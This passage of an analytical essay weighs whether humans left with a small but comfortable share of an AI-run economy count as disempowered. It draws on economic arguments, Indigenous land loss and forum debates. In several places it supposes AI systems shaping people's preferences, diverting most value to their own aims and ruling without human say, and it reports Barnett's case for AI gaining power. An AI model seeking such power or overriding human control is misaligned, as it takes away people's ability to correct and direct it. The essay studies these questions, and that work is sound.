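Smith says the argument holds even if computing gets cheaper. More AI makes society richer, which creates more valuable uses for AI, and somebody still has to choose among them. In a country where income per person is $10 million, he expects rich patients to readily pay $2,000 for an appointment.

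The argument from comparative advantage shows that people have something to contribute, but not that their contribution covers the cost of keeping them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or wages above a particular level. Mohseni makes the same objection in terms of θ. Comparative advantage implies that θ is below 1, but trade in the worked case requires it to be below 0.8. At θ = 0.9, people have a comparative advantage, but the AI still prefers to keep everything.

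Smith acknowledges that his argument requires a limit on AI that does not also limit people, such as a shortage of computing. A shortage of energy would not meet this requirement, because people need energy too. Suppose the energy and land that support his doctor for an hour could instead run a fifth as much computing as in his example, enough to produce $400 of engineering work. Ignoring the cost of chips, AI owners could pay up to $400 for those resources, while she earns $200. She would still be the right choice to see the patient, but she could not afford the energy and land she needs to live.

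Horses went through something like this. Their comparative advantage was pulling things, and their feed was getting cheaper when motor vehicles arrived. Smith argues that city land for stables and the human effort of looking after horses became too expensive. He also gives human examples. Farms take most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and growing crops for export probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

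He doubts the worst will happen. Chip factories are extremely expensive, and their cost has tended to double every four years, so cheap energy alone would not produce unlimited computing. He also expects most governments to tax AI owners or limit AI's energy use before they let people starve. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he described the main economic danger as data centres taking the land and energy people need, and called for laws to prevent it.

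Such laws could preserve a niche for a long time. But the people in it would then depend for their survival on a government willing to turn down the highest bidder, rather than on their comparative advantage. They would need political influence to keep the laws in place, while the bidders had much more money than they did.

### A people left with a small part of its land

Indigenous nations in the United States show that a people can survive after losing nearly all its land. *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) compared historical records of tribal lands with present-day boundaries and estimated that these nations had lost 98.9% or 93.9% of their land, depending on how it counted areas that several tribes shared. About 42% of the tribes in the historical records have no recognized land today. Those that still have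 land hold an average of 2.6% of their historical area.

Many of these nations still exist as political bodies and deal with the US federal government as governments. But forced migrations moved them an average of 239 kilometres, and in one case 2,774. Their present lands are on average hotter and drier than their historical lands, and less likely to lie above valuable oil and gas.

After American society had taken nearly all of the tribes' land, it kept finding uses for what was left. Randell and Curley (2023), in *Dams and tribal land loss in the United States*, describe how a policy of dividing reservations into private plots, begun in the late 1800s, took more than two thirds of the reservation land that treaties had guaranteed to tribes. Dams then flooded at least 1.13 million acres of tribal land. Of the dams that each flooded at least 100 acres of a reservation or raised a natural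 lake there, the federal government owns 72% and tribes own or co-own 6%.

The comparison with AI has serious limits. Settlers and governments took much of the land through violence, coerced treaties and legislation, whereas the bidding that Smith worries about could happen through voluntary sales. Members of Indigenous nations can also work and own property outside tribal land, so 2.6% is not their share of the economy. The land figures are rough because Farrell and colleagues mapped historical territories by whole counties, which can overstate them, while missing records probably make the total too low. Finally, the dispossessed and those who took their land were all human, so they had similar needs, and people could appeal to courts and consciences.

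Those appeals have sometimes worked. In 2020, the US Supreme Court ruled that the Muscogee (Creek) reservation in Oklahoma still legally existed because Congress had never formally abolished it. A state court then applied the same reasoning to four more tribes, and the five reservations together cover about 40% of Oklahoma. These rulings came more than a century after the state was founded on that land, and they depended on the willingness of the larger society's courts to enforce its treaties.

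## Whether a small but comfortable human share counts as disempowerment

Suppose the laws protecting human land and energy hold, and people live well for centuries on 1% of the economy. Writers on AI disagree about whether that counts as disempowerment, often because they use different standards without stating them.

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the automation company Mechanize, raised this problem in an April 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Barnett objected that "disempowerment" could mean that humans receive less than 1% of world income but live very well, or that they live in permanent poverty and oppression. He thinks the comfortable outcome is acceptable and more or less the default. Dung replied that he mainly meant oppression or extinction, but that the comfortable outcome would also be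 significant.

### Four standards

The least demanding standard for avoiding disempowerment is that people have enough to live on. A higher one, which Mohseni uses, is that their welfare is at least as good as before AI. People might also want control over their own community, including its schools and courts, without outsiders being able to overrule them. The most demanding standard is that people have a say in the direction of civilization, including the parts where no humans live or work.

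Barnett's comfortable outcome meets the standard of pre-AI welfare. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* applies the most demanding standard, under which people could remain numerous and prosperous and still be permanently disempowered.

According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Bales distinguishes three senses of disempowerment in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024). In domination, AI systems exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. People in a rich, self-governing town could avoid the first two and still be disenfranchised.

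Suppose humans once received all 100 units of an economy's output. The economy then grows a thousandfold to 100,000 units, and the same number of people receive 1% of it. Their income is now 1,000 units, ten times what they received before.

| Standard | Does the outcome meet it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to live on | Yes | Necessities must not become more than 50 times as expensive |
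| Pre-AI welfare | Yes | Land, food and energy must not become more than 19 times as expensive |
| Control over one's own community | Could go either way | Whether outsiders can overrule the residents |
| A say in the direction of civilization | No | Humans would need political rights over the other 99% |

The price limits come from a simple budget measured in manufactured goods. In this example, people used to spend 50 units on land, food and energy and 50 on everything else, and their income is now 1,000 units. If land, food and energy become 19 times as expensive, the old purchases cost 50 × 19 + 50 = 1,000 units, which is all of their income. Above that price, people can't afford to live as they did, although new medicines might make up for it. If they need 20 of the original 50 units of land, food and energy to survive, survival takes their whole income once those prices reach 50 times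 the old level.

Income doesn't determine whether people control their community. Two towns could have the same income but differ in who makes the decisions. In the first, residents elect a council, and its decision to keep a river undammed binds the AI-run firms upstream. In the second, an excellent AI administrator makes every decision and residents can't dismiss it, though they may well have better roads than the first town.

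Money also buys people very little influence over the rest of the economy. If AI-run firms value a project at 2,000 units, people would need two years' income to pay them to abandon it. A binding vote could stop the project without any payment, so humans with 1% of income could in principle meet even the most demanding standard if the government still carried out their decisions.

### Why a shrinking share might be acceptable

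The simplest argument is that the economy may grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. If the thousandfold growth in the example takes a century, the economy grows by about 7.2% a year. The human share falls by 4.5% a year, from 100% to 1%, but human income still rises by 2.3% a year. Over a long lifetime, a person's income would increase roughly tenfold.

This argument works for standards that depend on how much people can buy. Influence over shared decisions is different because the total is fixed. A board with nine seats still has nine seats when the company is a thousand times larger, and if AI systems take eight of them, growth doesn't make up for the votes humans lost.

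Barnett gave a more ambitious defence in January 2025, in a forum reply to *Gradual Disempowerment*. Like Millidge, he compares humans with the aristocracy that lost influence in the Industrial Revolution. He says most people don't regard that loss as a tragedy, because individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off and everyone else mostly gained. Barnett argues that humans could likewise prosper while AI systems became more powerful, and that those systems may have interests that deserve moral consideration. He compares them to children, whom parents allow to grow up and pursue their own goals, so long as they do it peacefully and lawfully.

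Another forum user, Ian Turner, asked what humans would have to trade if machines were better at almost everything. Barnett answered that people could live off their property, as retirees do. Turner replied that AI systems would probably manage capital better and eventually own all of it. However, people can grow much richer even while their share of wealth falls.

Turner's doubts about the law are harder to answer. Barnett points out that any individual is extremely weak compared with the rest of society, yet most people don't fear that everyone else will kill them and take their belongings. Turner asks whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system to keep humans out of their habitat. The answer, like Hanson's case for relying on property law, depends on whether AI systems would have their own reasons to uphold laws that protect humans.

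The aristocracy comparison also leaves out what happened to the aristocrats' descendants. A duke's great-granddaughter can vote, start a company or run for office like anyone else. Her class lost its privileges, but she belongs to the public that gained power. Humans would be in a similar position only if they could take part in an AI-run society on roughly equal terms. Otherwise they would live comfortably but have little or no say in how that society is run.

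Even the English monarchy's loss of power was not especially peaceful. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recalls that Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and that a later revolt overthrew James II. Their successors gave up much of their remaining power without a fight and kept their comforts. On this reading, later kings accepted a settlement that kept them comfortable because they had seen what happened to kings who resisted.

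The moral part of Barnett's argument depends on whether AI systems can benefit from having power. Commoners could enjoy the food, education and freedom they gained. If AI systems have no experiences and no other interests that matter morally, they can't benefit from humans losing influence, and human comfort is the only remaining reason to accept that loss.

### Whether most people have any influence to lose

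In November 2025, Millidge argued that almost everyone already lives with gradual disempowerment. If a typical worker quits, someone much like her takes the job. Her purchases don't change prices, and her vote almost never decides an election. Nobody asked her whether she wanted smartphones or social media. Even powerful people usually control only one part of society. A politician may be helpless against cultural change, and a technology billionaire can do little about the global economy.

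Yet Millidge says most people are reasonably happy because they care much more about their families, friends and work than about the course of history. He asks why such a person should mind if AI systems, instead of human bankers and engineers, make the decisions she never influenced. She might live much better in an AI-run economy, as long as she still received some of its output.

The human share could be tiny. Low estimates put the number of galaxies in the observable universe at about 200 billion, so even a billionth of them would be 200 galaxies. Millidge compares this fraction with what rich societies already give away, including about 0.1% of GDP in foreign aid. He also suggests that a small human share might be safer than a large one, since AI systems would gain little by coordinating to take it. But he thinks a single dominant AI without human values would have no reason to leave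 people anything, and that intense competition among many AI systems could eliminate whatever they gave.

Millidge's description of ordinary life is largely right, but it concerns what one person can change while everyone else carries on as before. Suppose a million people vote in an election, and each is equally likely to choose either candidate. One vote decides the result about once in 1,250 such elections, and in most real elections the chance is far smaller. If the government makes the election advisory, each voter loses that small chance and may never miss it, but the million voters together lose all their control over the result.

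Workers and customers are in the same position. One worker's resignation changes nothing, but a general strike can bring down a government. A woman who has never personally influenced her city's water supply still drinks clean water partly because officials expect voters to punish them if people fall ill. Her comfort depends on influence she has only as part of a large group.

This collective influence is already weaker than the election example suggests. A majority of citizens usually can't order a particular company to switch off a data centre, because legal protections prevent it. But a large, determined majority can often get the law changed, and that possibility affects how companies and officials behave in advance. Millidge accepts that losing this collective influence would be "certainly very bad" for humanity as a whole. His argument is better support for the claim that many people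 might not notice or care about the loss than for the claim that they would be safe afterwards.

### Why comfort might still be a catastrophe

The forum post *Permanent disempowerment is the baseline* describes a future in which people live extremely well but never get more than a tiny part of the universe's resources. Superintelligent systems would need nothing from people, so they would have no reason to exploit them the way farms exploit animals. If the systems cared about humanity even slightly, they could give it excellent technology and government without giving up much. People would find it much harder to get more matter and energy, because even a superintelligence needs them.

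In the comments, the poster roughly guesses a 20% chance of extinction, a 2% chance that humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe, and a 1% chance of a future seriously at odds with what people would want. If these outcomes don't overlap, the remaining 77% is apparently mostly comfortable disempowerment. The percentages aren't calculated, but they show that someone can think a pleasant future is the most likely one and still consider it a great loss.

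The size of the loss depends on what makes a future good. In the thousandfold economy, suppose there are 100 people with 10 units each. The other 99,000 units could support 9,900 more people at the same standard. Someone who cares only about how well the existing 100 live may see nothing wrong. Someone who thinks that more flourishing lives make a better future would say that people have only 1% of what they could have had. If the AI systems' own lives are valuable, as Barnett thinks they may be, much of the missing 99% may not be lost.

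Comfort may also be temporary. Another commenter on the post argues that AI systems would have to value people just enough to support them but not enough to share power with them. If they valued people a little less, they would use the resources for something else. Mowshowitz expects humans to lose an increasing share of real resources and thinks they would be unlikely to survive this for long.

The post's defenders reply that preserving all of humanity would take exceptionally few resources, and that people already pay to preserve endangered species and historical objects. A sceptic in the comments borrows an analogy from Yudkowsky. If a superintelligence built a shell of solar collectors around the sun, leaving Earth enough sunlight would be about as small a sacrifice for it as giving away a couple of dollars is for a billionaire, but most people can't get that money from a billionaire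 by asking.

People who accept a small share also need some way to change their minds later. Suppose that in any given year there is a 1% chance that whoever controls the economy stops providing for humans. If people can do nothing about it, their comfort has a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. If the risk in any good year is the same but people can restore good conditions in ten years on average, good periods last about 100 years and bad ones about ten. People are then comfortable roughly 91% of the time, provided that they survive the bad decades.

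So even someone who cares only about welfare has a reason to want lasting influence over the rest of civilization. Control of one town would not be enough if its food, electricity or defence depended on decisions made elsewhere. This reason is weaker if AI systems are extremely reliable. If the yearly risk of losing their comfort were one in a million, people with no influence would still have a 99.9% chance of keeping it for a thousand years. But it is hard to know that the risk is that low before giving up the means to correct a mistake.

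### Handing decisions to AI that serves people

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson rejects the assumption that people lose whenever AI makes the decisions. He argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that a better-motivated, more capable AI could bring about more of what people want. Refusing to hand over control might therefore be a grave mistake. He compares leaving big decisions to humans with letting a ten-year-old make them.

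*Reframing AI Loss of Control* raises the similar possibility that humanity could keep control over what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A patient who chooses to have an operation doesn't direct the surgeon's hands, but she still has some control over her health. She would have much less if she could never refuse treatment or change surgeons.

In a reply to Davidson's essay, Jan Kulveit asks whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, officials might approve whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving from a republic towards a dictatorship. Like Duvenaud, he uses monarchs as an example. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has practically no say in taxes or spending.

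Davidson reasonably asks why officials wouldn't notice they were losing control and change the AI's goals, or why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people. But an AI could protect people very well without letting them decide anything. That outcome would meet the standard of pre-AI welfare but fail the most demanding standard.

Kulveit also doubts that wealth would protect people's preferences. Some very rich people already take their ideas from anonymous online accounts run by people with almost no money. If AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, they could shape what people wanted. Davidson replies that humans would own those systems. Another participant answers that the owners might be shareholders in companies competing to produce the most addictive material, as human publishers already do. People might then get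 everything they asked for from an AI-run economy that had shaped their preferences.

Davidson also argues that people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it appears. An AI takeover might leave no time to respond, but a slow decline would give people years to study the problem with the help of powerful AI. He finds it hard to see why the few people who lead the dominant states and AI companies would fail to coordinate if truthful AI advisers warned them that they were about to lose everything.

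A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replies that leaders may knowingly accept the loss. A leader might agree to be rich and powerful for a century and then let an AI take over his domain. Others would have to make similar deals or fall behind. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to divide the benefits.

Davidson describes a version of this problem in which about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries compete by using AI systems that give people a little value and divert more than 99% of it to their own aims. The leaders expect to survive in comfort, so they have little selfish reason to stop. People come to prefer AI advisers that play down the danger, and they treat warnings as attacks on their status. Davidson calls the scenario coherent but thinks such a large cultural change is unlikely.

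His hope for a timely response is strongest where people face death or poverty. In the discussion he grants that AI advisers might warn people about such disasters but not warn them enough about relative disempowerment, or about a future much worse than it could have been. This matters for a comfortable human minority because, if living standards rise every year, there may be no obvious moment when people notice the problem and decide to respond.

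### Whether people would resist a comfortable decline

In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios lack worked-out social mechanisms, and he cites cases of resistance to earlier technologies. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win protection from AI. Jedlička expects conflict between groups whose living depends on AI and groups it has harmed.

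He proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect a technological one. If enough voters, workers and officials believe that superhuman AI is coming, they may regulate it, fight over it or halt it before it exists. Predicting disempowerment could therefore help prevent it.

The critique offers a plausible social reason for Davidson's hope. It suggests that a smooth, worldwide decline is less likely, but permanent disempowerment would be just as bad if it happened. Jedlička also says that governments might suppress a revolt and strengthen the existing order for decades.

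The comfortable case is also where his mechanisms are weakest. He expects resistance from people who have lost jobs, income or autonomy, particularly if governments don't compensate them through redistribution or protected roles. A generous income would remove one of the main grievances. People might still resent an AI system that told them where to live or how to raise their children, but they would have less reason to organize against a decision about distant factories or another planet, even if they and their descendants could never reverse it.
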